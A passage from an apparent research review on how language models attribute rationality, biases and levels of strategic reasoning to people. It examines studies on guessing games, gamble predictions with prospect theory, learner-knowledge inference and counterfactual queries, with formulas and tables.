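where τ is the average level in the population. With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. That implies an average of 40 and a guess of 27.

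Most people reason at shallow levels. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites an experiment with a game of this kind in which 73% of players were at level 1 or 2 and fewer than 5% were at level 3. People also adjust to their opponents. Earlier work cited in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that players guess lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

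An early study, *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025), treated depth of reasoning as a measure of the models' own skill. It estimated a τ of 2.4 for GPT-4 and 4.4 for OpenAI's o1 in the standard game, where the target is two-thirds of the average. When the target was four-thirds of the average, so that reasoning leads up to 100, the estimate fell to 1.0 for o1 and to 0 for the other five models. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions in which reasoning leads to lower numbers. A stable belief about how deeply people think should not depend on the multiplier. The human estimates also varied, from 0 to 3.0 across versions of the game, so a single estimate of τ is weak evidence about either people or models.

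Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, came closer to measuring attributed depth by changing only the description of the opponents. Each of 28 models played the two-thirds game 50 times against each of three types of opponent, described as humans, other AI models, or AI models "like you". Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI opponents, typically 0 compared with 20 against humans. OpenAI's o1, for instance, had a median guess of 21 against humans and guessed 0 every time against AI models.

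A guess of 20 is right if the average guess is 30, which corresponds to a reasoning level of about 1.3. The average in Nagel's classic 1995 experiment was 36.7, or a level of about 0.8, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). The models therefore seem to attribute slightly too much depth to people, consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that models overestimate human rationality. Lack of skill can't explain the guesses of 20, since the same models guess 0 against other opponents, but memorization might, because the game and its typical results appear in many textbooks and papers. Kim interprets the difference in guesses between opponents as self-awareness, but a model could produce it just by attributing shallower reasoning to people than to AI systems.

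The other seven models are harder to interpret. Claude 3 Haiku's median guess was 33 against every opponent, which could mean that it expected them all to be at level 0 or that it could reason only one step.

The level of reasoning also depends on the assumed starting point. Teo found that the largest of six Qwen 2.5 models guessed 44.44 at every temperature. That guess reflects less than one level of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but exactly two rounds from a starting point of 100.

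Teo also had the models play a repeated game in which players contribute tokens to a shared pot. The largest model contributed more when the number of rounds was indefinite than when it was fixed. But it did not cut its contribution in the final round, even when the prompt identified that round, whereas people typically contribute less near the end. These results concern the model's own play, and it could have kept contributing because it expected others to do so or because it failed to reason back from the end.

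### Opponents of known depth

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used opponents whose depth of reasoning they had set. They tested 2,099 agents, each a separate run of a language model, and 251 people. In one of the two games, rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds. The models chose between the letters J, Q and Z instead of rock, paper and scissors because they are biased towards some of those names.

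GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, won more than people did at every opponent level, and it did better against more sophisticated opponents. People did slightly worse against more sophisticated opponents, and DeepSeek's model did much worse. Sohail and colleagues fitted a model of the players' changing beliefs to their moves. GPT-5's moves matched the right belief about the opponent at all three levels. The moves of people and DeepSeek's model clearly matched the right belief only against level 0 opponents, and partly matched it against level 1.

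The researchers estimated these beliefs from the players' moves rather than asking the players about their opponent. The main comparison leaves out the 45% of rounds in which the fitted model gave no level a probability above one half. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher. The comparison with people was uneven because each prompt listed the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them.

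In the other game, the players act as employees who choose whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's choice before each move, its average winnings rose by more than half, even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Across the groups, players who switched between working and shirking more often tended to win more, so a good score is poor evidence that a model has understood its opponent.

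*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* separates what a model expects from how it plays. The study uses games in which every level of reasoning up to at least 9 leads to a different move, which many games do not guarantee. In a simple bargaining game, for example, a level-2 player makes the same demand as a level-0 player. Four models from 2026 saw 30 moves by an opponent and had to infer that opponent's level. Another language model then read each model's written reasoning and extracted the move it expected from the opponent, so the researchers could compare that expectation with the model's own move.

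Even when the past moves contained little noise, the models made the right move in 81% to 91% of trials in one game but in less than 3% in another. Their moves mostly agreed with their expectations, except against the shallowest and deepest opponents. Against level-0 opponents, the models identified the opponent accurately but then reasoned several steps too far. Against the deepest opponents, they identified the level almost exactly, yet in 64 of 80 trials they made the move of a player who doesn't reason about others at all. Inferring the models' expectations from those 64 moves alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

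An experimenter can test a model's skill separately from its beliefs by telling it what the other players will do and asking for the best reply. Kader and Lee did this before a two-player guessing game and dropped two models that failed almost every question. To measure a model's beliefs, the experimenter can ask it to predict, for example, the average guess of a group of 100 students. An answer of 37 would match the average among Nagel's players, whether or not the model could win the game.

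## Recovering the biases and mistaken beliefs a language model attributes to people

Different biases push a person's choices in different directions, so a single number like β can't describe them all. To find out which biases a language model attributes to people, an experimenter can compare the model's predictions about people with those of several theories of how people choose. The parameters of the best-fitting theory give the direction and size of the attributed bias.

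### Fitting theories of choice to predictions

Gambles are the usual test material because psychologists have studied them for decades and the arithmetic is simple. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so a 10% chance of $100 has an expected value of $10. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its utility to the person, which usually grows more slowly than the money. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. Their 1992 version uses

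w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is somewhat below 1, the person gives small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.61 from people's choices between possible gains. At that value, a person weights a 10% chance at about 19%. If every dollar is worth the same to them, they value the gamble at about $19 and prefer it to a sure $15.

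Prospect theory also bends the value of money:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ·(−x)^α for losses

Here α sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and λ sets how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual human benchmarks as about 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With an α of 0.88, the 10% chance of $100 is worth only $14.82 to the person, who narrowly prefers the sure $15. That choice would look normal to an observer, because expected value also favours the sure $15. The exaggerated chance and the reduced appeal of a large prize almost cancel out, so both can go unnoticed in a single gamble.

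An experimenter therefore needs many gambles. Suppose a language model predicts what percentage of people would choose each option in 200 of them. For each theory, a program calculates the value of both options, converts the values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, and adjusts the theory's parameters until the results are as close as possible to the language model's percentages. A theory with more parameters tends to fit better simply because it is more flexible. The experimenter can correct for this by testing each theory on gambles left out of the fit, or by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

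BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of answers, and L is the probability the fitted theory assigns to those answers. A lower score is better. With 200 answers, an extra parameter lowers the score only if it raises ln(L) by more than about 2.6.

The best candidate theory may still fit poorly. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), a study of models' own choices, found that prospect theory did not fit some models at all. When the theory does not fit, a fitted λ does not measure loss aversion.

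The gambles also determine which parameters an experimenter can recover. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies every value, so a person with a λ of 2 and a β of 0.5 chooses exactly like one with a λ of 1 and a β of 1. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) deal with this in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* by estimating one β for gains and another for losses. Adding gambles that mix gains with losses also helps. Someone with a λ of 2.25 who values money evenly and judges chances correctly refuses a coin toss that would win them $100 or lose them $50, because the loss feels like $112.50.

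### How a bias can look like a preference

Suppose an observer who has never heard of decision weights watches someone repeatedly choose a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $15. The choices are too consistent to be random errors, so the observer concludes that the person enjoys risk, meaning that $100 is worth more than ten times as much to them as $10. A utility of x^1.37 reproduces the person's $19 valuation of the gamble. The table shows the sure amount that three people would find as good as each gamble.

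| Chance of winning $100 | Goes by expected value | Distorts chances (γ = 0.61) | Enjoys risk (utility x^1.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $19 | $19 |
| 50% | $50 | $42 | $60 |
| 90% | $90 | $71 | $93 |

No number of observations of the first gamble could distinguish the last two people, but the other gambles distinguish them easily. An assistant that wrongly concluded that the person who distorts the chances enjoys risk would turn down a sure $55 on their behalf for a 50% chance of $100. The person values that gamble at only $42, and its average payout is $50, so the sure $55 is better for them whether the distortion is a mistake or part of what they want.

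A mistaken belief can produce the same choice. Someone who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 19% would also prefer the gamble to the sure $15. Researchers can rule out this explanation by stating in the prompt that the person knows the true chance.

Knowing the reward lets the experimenter separate the bias from the preference. The person values the gamble at w(p)·u($100), where u is their utility for money, and their choice shows only how that value compares with u($15). If the experimenter has built an agent that values every dollar equally, dividing the sure amount by $100 gives the decision weight. The sure amounts of $19, $42 and $71 then give three points on the weighting curve.

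The prompt has to tell the language model about the reward, and the wording matters. "Each dollar is worth as much to her as any other" specifies the utility without specifying the weighting. "She wants to win as much money as possible" may lead the model to calculate the best choice instead of predicting what she will do.

The same confusion arises outside gambling. Abels and colleagues point out that a player who cooperates in a game may care about the other player, expect a favour in return, or have misjudged how the other player will respond. An observer who assumes the player makes perfect decisions has to explain the misjudgement as a preference.

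Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, reduced this kind of confusion by measuring the meanings of descriptions separately from the speaker's goals. Their prompts describe someone who has tasted another person's cake, privately rates it from one to five stars and has to comment on it. The theory gives the speaker separate weights for being informative, being kind and making a certain impression. A speaker who calls a one-star cake "not amazing" might be softening the verdict, or might think the phrase means "bad". The researchers therefore asked the language models whether a person giving each rating would think each description was true. With the meanings fixed, they estimated the weights from the models' choices among eight possible remarks.

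The fitted weights predicted held-out answers with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for weights drawn at random. Random weights are easy to beat, and a comparison with a rival theory of politeness would have been a harder test. The wording of the third-person prompt also switches from what the speaker would say to what "you would say", so the answers may mix what the models attribute to people with what they would say themselves.

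### Predicting 9,831 choices between gambles

Liu and colleagues carried out the most direct study of how language models expect people to handle risk. They used choices13k, a collection of about 13,000 choices between two gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each. The researchers kept the 9,831 problems in which participants saw the probabilities and learned the results of their choices. They asked five language models which gamble a person would choose, requesting either an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning first (chain-of-thought prompting).

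The table gives the correlations for predictions made with chain-of-thought reasoning. The middle column compares those predictions with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value.

| Source of the choices | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
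| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | – |

GPT-4o therefore predicted that people would almost always take the gamble with the higher expected value, but they often didn't. The predictions followed expected value so closely largely because the model reasoned before answering. When GPT-4 Turbo answered immediately, its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with expected value and 0.60 with people's choices. Reasoning first more than doubled the correlation with expected value but barely changed the correlation with people's choices. Specifying the person's age and gender didn't change the correlation with expected value, which was between 0.96 and 0.97 for all six profiles.

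The comparison between 0.94 and 0.48 somewhat exaggerates the models' error. With reasoning, each model gave one answer per problem, A or B, while the human figure for each problem was a proportion, such as 70%. Proportions can't match an all-or-nothing rule perfectly, even if most people follow it on every problem. If the better gamble always won a majority, with shares spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the correlation would be 0.87. This effect is too small to explain 0.48, so people do depart from expected value much more often than the models predicted.

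Liu and colleagues also asked what percentage of people would choose each gamble, which avoids the problem. With reasoning, the percentages from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o both correlated at 0.85 with expected value. Their average squared error against the human proportions was lower than that of the yes-or-no predictions, falling from 0.160 to 0.120 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.164 to 0.128 for GPT-4o. The models still overestimated people's rationality, but the answer format caused part of the gap in the main result.

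The prompt is a more serious problem. It describes the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", so a model that calculates expected values might be following that description instead of revealing what it assumes about people. The prompt also says that the person will receive 10% of the reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward is negative. Someone who cared only about the bonus would therefore ignore the size of any loss. They would choose a coin toss to win or lose $20 (an average bonus of $1) over a sure $5 (a bonus of 50 cents), even though the sure $5 has the higher expected value. Some of the human choices that look irrational by expected value may have been sensible under these rules.

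The main finding holds despite these weaknesses, but its size is uncertain. An experimenter could measure the prompt's effect by removing the sentence about the goal and repeating the test. The prompt can keep the bonus rules, since they applied to the participants, but the standard of comparison should then include the best choice for earning the bonus.

### Which theory fits the predictions

Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories to GPT-4 Turbo's predictions of individual choices to see whether its immediate answers followed any pattern. The theories included simple rules of thumb, such as picking the gamble with the best worst outcome, and theories in which people anticipate regret or disappointment. The table shows the average squared error for some of them.

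| Theory | Error |
|---|---|
| Mixture of Theories | 0.098 |
| Prospect theory | 0.114 |
| Expected utility | 0.114 |
| Regret theory with utilities | 0.123 |
| Expected value | 0.161 |
| Best rule of thumb (avoid the option with the low payoff) | 0.182 |

Expected utility fit GPT-4 Turbo's answers much better than expected value did, which suggests that the model did not treat every dollar as equally valuable to people. Prospect theory fit almost no better than expected utility, and its fitted weighting curve was nearly straight. GPT-4 Turbo's answers therefore showed little sign of the distortion in the $15 example, although people show it reliably.

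The winning theory, Mixture of Theories, combines two curves for the value of money with two for the weighting of probabilities. When other researchers fitted it to people's choices, one weighting curve was straight and the other was S-shaped. GPT-4 Turbo also had one straight weighting curve, but its other one was almost flat. A flat curve gives all outcomes the same weight whatever their probability, so it treats a 10% chance of $100 as an even chance, worth $50. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 Turbo mostly predicted that people would be roughly rational, but ignored the probabilities in a minority of cases.

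It is doubtful that the flat curve represents a belief about people. GPT-4 Turbo took the probabilities into account when it reasoned, so it may have failed to use them when it had to answer at once. A curve fitted to its answers would include the effects of that failure. Asking the model to calculate the expected value of the same gambles under the same conditions would help to settle the matter. If it ignored the probabilities there too, the flat curve would reflect its arithmetic and not its view of people. Liu and colleagues fitted the 18 theories only to the immediate answers, so it is unknown which theory best fits any model's reasoned predictions, beyond the fact that these are close to expected value.

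### Inferring preferences from 47 choices

For the inverse questions, Liu and colleagues adapted a 2017 psychology experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp. Participants in the original experiment saw 47 choices between groups of items and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Choosing a bag with one black sweet over a bag with red, brown, yellow and blue sweets is strong evidence that the chooser likes black ones, but taking a bag that contains a black sweet is no evidence if it was the only bag. In another version of the experiment, the items were electric shocks, which the chooser wanted to avoid.

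The language models compared every pair of choices, 1,081 in all, and a program ranked the choices by how many comparisons each one won. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking for sweets had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. It was also compared with the rankings of two reference observers that assume softmax choice. The correlation was 0.95 with the observer that scored a choice by the average utility it implied for the item, and 0.94 with the one that used the probability that the item was the chooser's favourite. For shocks, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.87 with people and at most 0.74 with the reference observers. Without reasoning, its correlation with people fell to 0.65 for sweets and 0.51 for shocks.

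People's rankings also closely matched those of the reference observers, with correlations of 0.98 for sweets. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that language models, like people, overestimate how rational people are. They suggest that edited text may contribute, because writers have removed mistakes from it. They also cite earlier research which found that people predict others will be closer to neutral about risk than they are themselves. But nobody asked people to predict the 9,831 choices, so the study can't show whether the models overestimate rationality more or less than people do.

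The inverse results provide less evidence about biases than the forward results do. The sweets and shocks involve no probabilities, so an observer who thinks people exaggerate small chances would rank the choices the same way as one who doesn't. The rankings probably reveal little about β either. A higher β makes every choice stronger evidence, but choosing one sweet over four is still stronger evidence than choosing one over one. Liu and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that the models consistently view people as rational. The results are compatible with that conclusion, but the experiments hardly test the same assumptions. A better test of consistency would use the same gambles for forward and inverse questions, for example by asking whether someone who takes the 10% chance over $15 enjoys risk or misjudges chances.

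### Evidence from newer models

All five models in the study date from 2024. As of December 2026, no known study has repeated the full comparison with expected value on newer models, but several studies have tested how well models reproduce people's decisions.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including choices13k. A score of 0 means a model did no better than giving every answer the same probability, and 100 means a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and letting it reason more lowered its score slightly to 39.5. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning brought predictions little closer to people's choices. But the overall score also covers other kinds of questions, such as moral dilemmas and personality tests, so it doesn't show whether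 the models still expect people to follow expected value.

Other results suggest that language models do not always err by assuming people are too rational. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted lottery choices from each participant's age, gender, education and income. Both expected people to be more averse to risk than they were, whereas assuming that people follow expected value would have meant predicting no aversion. The error was larger when the models worked in Chinese, even though the participants mostly used that language in daily life. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) does report excess rationality. Language models playing the participants in business experiments made the same kinds of error as people but came closer to the best decisions on average.

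Models can also exaggerate people's biases. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make decisions in conversation with a chatbot. Some problems tested framing, in which describing the same options differently changes people's choices. Others tested status quo bias, a preference for whichever option is presented as the current one. Pilli and Nallur then gave language models each person's details and the earlier conversation, and asked them to answer as that person.

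The researchers measured each bias with Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. An h of 0.2 corresponds to a shift from 50% to 60%, and an h of 1.77 to a shift from 11% to 89%. After a simple conversation, the framing effect in a problem about risky plans was 0.21 for people and 1.77 for GPT-4.1. In a problem about job offers, status quo bias was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1.

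Pilli and Nallur set the temperature to 0, which probably explains part of the exaggeration, since it can turn a slight lean towards one option into near unanimity. The role-play prompts also make the answers weaker evidence of what GPT-4.1 attributes to other people. When told to be highly susceptible to biases, GPT-4.1 showed a strong bias even in an investment problem where people showed almost none. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1 overall. With the plainest prompt, it was right about whether people showed a bias in 4 of 12 cases, compared with 9 for GPT-4.1.

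Models may exaggerate some biases and miss others because they recognise only some of the problems, though no one has tested this directly. Framing and status quo problems are textbook examples, so a model may recognise them and give the textbook answer. The gambles in choices13k are unfamiliar sets of numbers, and a model that reasons about them may just do the arithmetic. An experimenter could check this by testing for the same bias in a famous problem and an unfamiliar one with the same structure. If the model attributed the bias to people only in the famous version, it would be recalling experiments rather than applying a general view of people.

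Training can change which biases a model attributes to people in its explanations. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), a small Qwen model learned to predict people's choices in the choices13k dataset by first generating explanations. These explanations began to include the overweighting of small probabilities, regret and the salience of losses. Fitting prospect theory to the model's predictions would show whether it had also learned how strong people's distortions are, since a model can include a bias in its explanation without adjusting its prediction correctly.

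*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models' own preferences were more like people's. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found only weak loss aversion in models' own gambles. Neither study measured what models expect of people.

### Inferring what a learner does not know

People also choose badly because they lack information. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a language model acts as a teacher who has to work out what a learner doesn't know. The learner travels down a network of numbered circles, each worth some points, and takes the best path it knows. It knows only some of the links between the circles and plans as if the others did not exist, so its missing knowledge works like a mistaken belief about the network. The teacher sees all the links and points,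 as well as the learner's path, and reveals one link that should help the learner do better next time.

In an example from the instructions, the learner goes from circle 0 through circles 1 and 5 to circle 8 and earns 4 points. Taking the link from circle 5 to circle 7 instead would have earned 6. The learner takes the best path it knows, so it must be unaware of that link, and revealing it raises the next score to 6. Revealing the link from circle 5 to circle 9 would be useless because that path is worth only 3.

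A reference observer can make this reasoning exact. The example has 17 links, so there are 131,072 possible sets of known links. Only 16,384 of those sets contain the learner's path, and the path is as good as any other the learner knows in only 6,144 of these. None of the 6,144 includes the link from 5 to 7. About a third include the link from 1 to 4, which could have led to 5 points if the learner had also known the link from 4 to 7. An observer who assumes a rational learner is therefore certain that the learner doesn't know the link from 5 to 7, and about two-thirds sure that the learner doesn't know the link from 1 to 4. An observer who considers only whether the path was possible would give each link a 50% chance of being unknown.

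Harootonian and colleagues fitted several theories of teaching to the choices of 12 language models with the softmax rule, and compared the fits using BIC. The Bayes-Optimal Teacher infers which links the learner is missing, as in the example, and reveals the link with the highest expected benefit. This is inverse planning where the unknown is the learner's beliefs. Psychologists call such reasoning about another mind mentalising. Weaker versions skip part of the inference. The main rival, the Reward Heuristic, ignores the learner and picks the link whose two circles have the most points. Other rivals also look for valuable links without representing the learner.

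The Bayes-Optimal Teacher best explained most of the language models overall, but different theories best explained different runs of o3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the models scored close to this teacher, and networks that people found hard were usually hard for the models too. People also varied, with some mentalising and others following simple rules.

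The researchers tried two prompting interventions. Before teaching, some models had to mark three links that the learner probably didn't know, and others had to mark three links attached to high-value circles. All of them then taught on new networks where the Reward Heuristic works poorly. In an earlier experiment with people, marking unknown links had improved teaching, and the benefit lasted after they stopped marking them. The language models marked sensible links but did not reliably teach better afterwards. Several taught worse, especially after marking high-value links. Some models already taught nearly as well as possible, which may explain the lack of benefit but not the decline.

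The study provides good evidence that language models can use an assumption of rationality to infer missing knowledge. It doesn't show that they would make the assumption unprompted, because the instructions state that the learner took the best available path. To test this, an experimenter could omit that statement or use learners who sometimes take a worse path by mistake. A teacher that still attributed every missed opportunity to ignorance would be underestimating how often the learner makes mistakes.

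A good fit also doesn't show how a model reached its choices. As Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge, simple rules often select the same link as the Bayes-Optimal Teacher. A model could also have learned to associate certain patterns of paths and points with the best link, without working out what the learner knows. In the example, the rule "reveal the most valuable link that the learner could have taken next but didn't" selects the link from 5 to 7, and so does the Reward Heuristic. BIC compares only the theories on the list, so it can't exclude a rule that nobody included.

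Asking the model directly what the learner knows would be more informative. In the example, a model that infers correctly should assign a probability of zero to the learner knowing the link from 5 to 7, about one third to the link from 1 to 4, and one half to a link that could not have affected the choice. Correct probabilities would not prove that the model uses them when it teaches. To test this, the experimenter could change the points so that the same path implies different missing links, and check whether the stated probabilities and the advice change together.

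## Counterfactual queries and changes to a model's internal states

A single prediction fits many assumptions. If a language model predicts that a colleague will take the better of two drinks 70% of the time, it may expect the colleague to follow the softmax rule, to choose wrongly 30% of the time regardless of the stakes, or to value extra points at less than their stated amount. More questions of the same kind may not show which assumption the model makes, but a counterfactual query can, because the assumptions lead to different predictions about what the colleague would do if one feature of the situation were different.

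### Doubling the rewards

Suppose the better drink is worth 20 points to the colleague and the other is worth 10. A 70% prediction for the better drink means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. If both rewards double, the gap between them doubles, and under the softmax rule with a fixed β the log odds double too. This squares the odds, giving 5.44 to 1, so the prediction should rise to 84%.

The table gives the calculated predictions for four assumptions that all start at 70%.

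| Assumption about the colleague | Rewards of 20 and 10 | Both doubled (40 and 20) | 20 added to both (40 and 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with fixed β, every point worth the same | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| Softmax with fixed β, utility is the logarithm of the points | 70% | 70% | 59% |
| Errs in 30% of choices | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Takes more care when more is at stake (β proportional to the total points) | 70% | 97% | 88% |

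If the model answered 72% after the doubling, its answer would be close to what either logarithmic utility or a constant error rate predicts, and inconsistent with a fixed β and evenly valued points. Adding 20 points to both rewards would distinguish between the first two assumptions. But the model may also have ignored the doubling. The experimenter can check by swapping the two rewards. All four assumptions then predict that the colleague takes the originally better drink 30% of the time, so a model that still answers 70% isn't using the numbers.

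Models' own choices can stay almost the same when the prizes get larger. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Raising all the prizes tenfold changed each model's average choice by at most 4.4 percentage points, although some choices were already so one-sided that they had little room to change.

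Foster also raised one of the matching player's prizes to four times its original value. In equilibrium, that player still chooses each action half the time, while the opponent chooses the action that allows the large prize 13% of the time, down from 50%. When the models reasoned before answering, all six chose the action that could win the large prize in at least 95% of replies, much as people had done in an earlier experiment. That action is the best reply to an opponent who chooses evenly, but a player who never considered the opponent would also choose it. An experimenter would have to ask a model to predict the opponent's choice at both prize levels to learn what it assumes about the opponent.

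### Distance, knowledge, time pressure and experience

At the fork described earlier, one path gives a reward of 1 after one step and the other gives a reward of 5 after four steps. Suppose a language model predicts that a person will take the far path only 27% of the time. Softmax noise alone can't reduce the probability of choosing the better option below 50%, but at least three other assumptions can produce the 27% figure. The person may look only three steps ahead, may discount each step by half, or may wrongly believe that a gate on the far path is locked. β is 2.67 for the discounter and 1 for the other two. The table shows how often each person would take the far path after various changes.

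| Change | Looks three steps ahead | Discounts by half | Thinks the gate is locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Both rewards doubled | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Far reward raised from 5 to 50 | 27% | 100% | 27% |
| Far reward one step nearer | 98% | 66% | 27% |
| Person knows the gate is open | 27% | 27% | 98% |

Doubling both rewards helped with the drinks but doesn't help here. Raising only the far reward affects only the discounter, and telling the person about the gate affects only the person with the false belief.

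Adding the same delay to both rewards tests whether a model attributes hyperbolic or constant discounting to people. The added delay can reverse a preference between $100 and $110 a day later under hyperbolic discounting, as described earlier, but it can't under a constant discount factor. At a factor of 0.9 per day, $100 today is worth slightly more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 99), and the same is true when both payments are 30 days further off (4.24 against 4.20). If a model assumes constant discounting, its predicted probability that a person chooses the $100 should therefore stay on the same side of 50% when both delays grow equally.

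None of these behaviour models includes time pressure, so the experimenter has to specify which parameter it would change. A far-sighted person with a β of 1 takes the far path 98% of the time. If hurrying halves β, the prediction falls to 88%, and no further drop in β could take it below 50%. If hurrying shortens the horizon to three steps, the prediction falls to 27%. An answer well below 50% would therefore mean that the language model assumes hurried people overlook the far reward, not just that they choose more carelessly.

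Experience could raise β, lengthen the horizon, correct a false belief, or turn a Naive hyperbolic discounter into a Sophisticated one. In the earlier example of the café and the donut shop, someone who has often given in to the donuts would learn to take a short detour around the shop. A model that attributes the donut stops to noise should predict only that an experienced walker makes fewer of them, not that the walker takes a detour.

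Changing what the person knew can greatly change forward answers but barely affect inverse ones. Suppose someone's favourite restaurant is worth 3 to them, the other is worth 1, a closed restaurant is worth nothing, and β is 1. They go to their favourite 88% of the time if they think it is open, and 27% of the time if they know it is closed. Now suppose an observer starts with even odds on which restaurant someone prefers, then sees them walk to restaurant K, which is closed. The observer should be 88% sure that the person prefers K if the person thought it was open, and 85% sure if the person knew it was closed, because someone who preferred the other restaurant would have had even more to lose by going to K. An experimenter who asked only the inverse question might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored what the person knew.

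The experimenter can also change who is acting. The behaviour models don't specify how a child differs from an adult, but they require the difference to be consistent across choices. Suppose a language model predicts that adults take the better of two drinks 84% of the time and children 70%. If both groups have the same utilities, these predictions imply that children's β is about half that of adults. For another pair of drinks where the language model predicts 70% for adults, it should predict about 60% for children. A different answer would suggest that it uses separate expectations for each situation instead of one noise level for each kind of person.

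### A chess player and a monkey

Armstrong's questions to GPT-3 about Garry Kasparov were an early, informal use of counterfactual queries. In one prompt, Kasparov played the computer Deep Blue for $700,000 and moved his queen to d3 when d4 would have been better. GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. In the other, he made the same poor move against his young daughter while trying to encourage her to play. GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

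Both answers are sensible, but the two prompts differ in the opponent, the prize and the stated wish to encourage. GPT-3's explanation for the Deep Blue game cited Kasparov's fame, his passion for chess and the money, but not his move. GPT-3 may therefore have inferred the goal from the setting alone, which would reveal its prior about what people want but not its prior about how often they make mistakes.

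Asking about both a good move and a bad one against each opponent would separate the two. Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that Kasparov wants to win, and expects a player who doesn't care about winning to make a poor move half the time. If the observer expects a grandmaster who is trying to win to make poor moves 5% of the time, seeing one should lower its confidence to 47%. If it expects 25%, its confidence should fall only to 82%. The size of the drop would therefore show how error-prone the model assumes a grandmaster is.

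Liu and colleagues changed a single feature of the prompt by asking GPT-4o to predict a monkey's choices between gambles instead of a person's. With step-by-step reasoning, the predictions for the monkey had a correlation of 0.87 with expected value, compared with 0.96 to 0.97 for the predictions about people. The monkey predictions also matched real human choices better, with a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 when the prompts described people.

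This result supports the conclusion that GPT-4o expected people to be too rational. GPT-4o changed its predictions only slightly, though in the right direction. If it gave one answer per problem and chose each gamble about equally often, a correlation of 0.87 means that it expected the monkey to depart from expected value in about 7% of problems, compared with about 2% for people. The correlation doesn't show what kind of departure it expected. GPT-4o might have assumed that the monkey had a lower β, disliked risk or followed a simple rule of thumb, and fitting the 18 theories of choice to the monkey predictions would help to distinguish these possibilities. The effect of switching to a monkey also depended on whether GPT-4o reasoned before answering. When it answered immediately, the switch slightly lowered the correlation with human choices, to 0.48.

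For many changes, a theory predicts only a direction. That was how Ma and colleagues scored models in the image tests described earlier. They tracked the weight that each model gave to what it expected from earlier trials:

w = τₚ / (τₚ + τₓ)

where τₚ is the precision of the expectations and τₓ is the precision of what it sees. The researchers made five changes that should raise this weight. They blurred the images by a constant amount, blurred them more and more, lengthened the history of earlier trials, stated the range of recent values, or told the model that the data were noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer. A model gained a point for each increase in the weight and lost one for each decrease, unless it was almost ignoring the image, so scores over three tasks could range from −15 to 15.

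GPT-5 Mini scored about 12, Llama 4 Maverick 11 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 1. Ma and colleagues argue that such shifts reveal more than a theory's fit to answers under fixed conditions, since a rule of thumb can fit those answers just as well. However, telling a model to behave like a Bayesian observer partly tests whether it follows instructions. A score based on direction also gives full marks for small shifts, such as a move from 70% to 72% in the drinks example.

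### Keeping everything else the same

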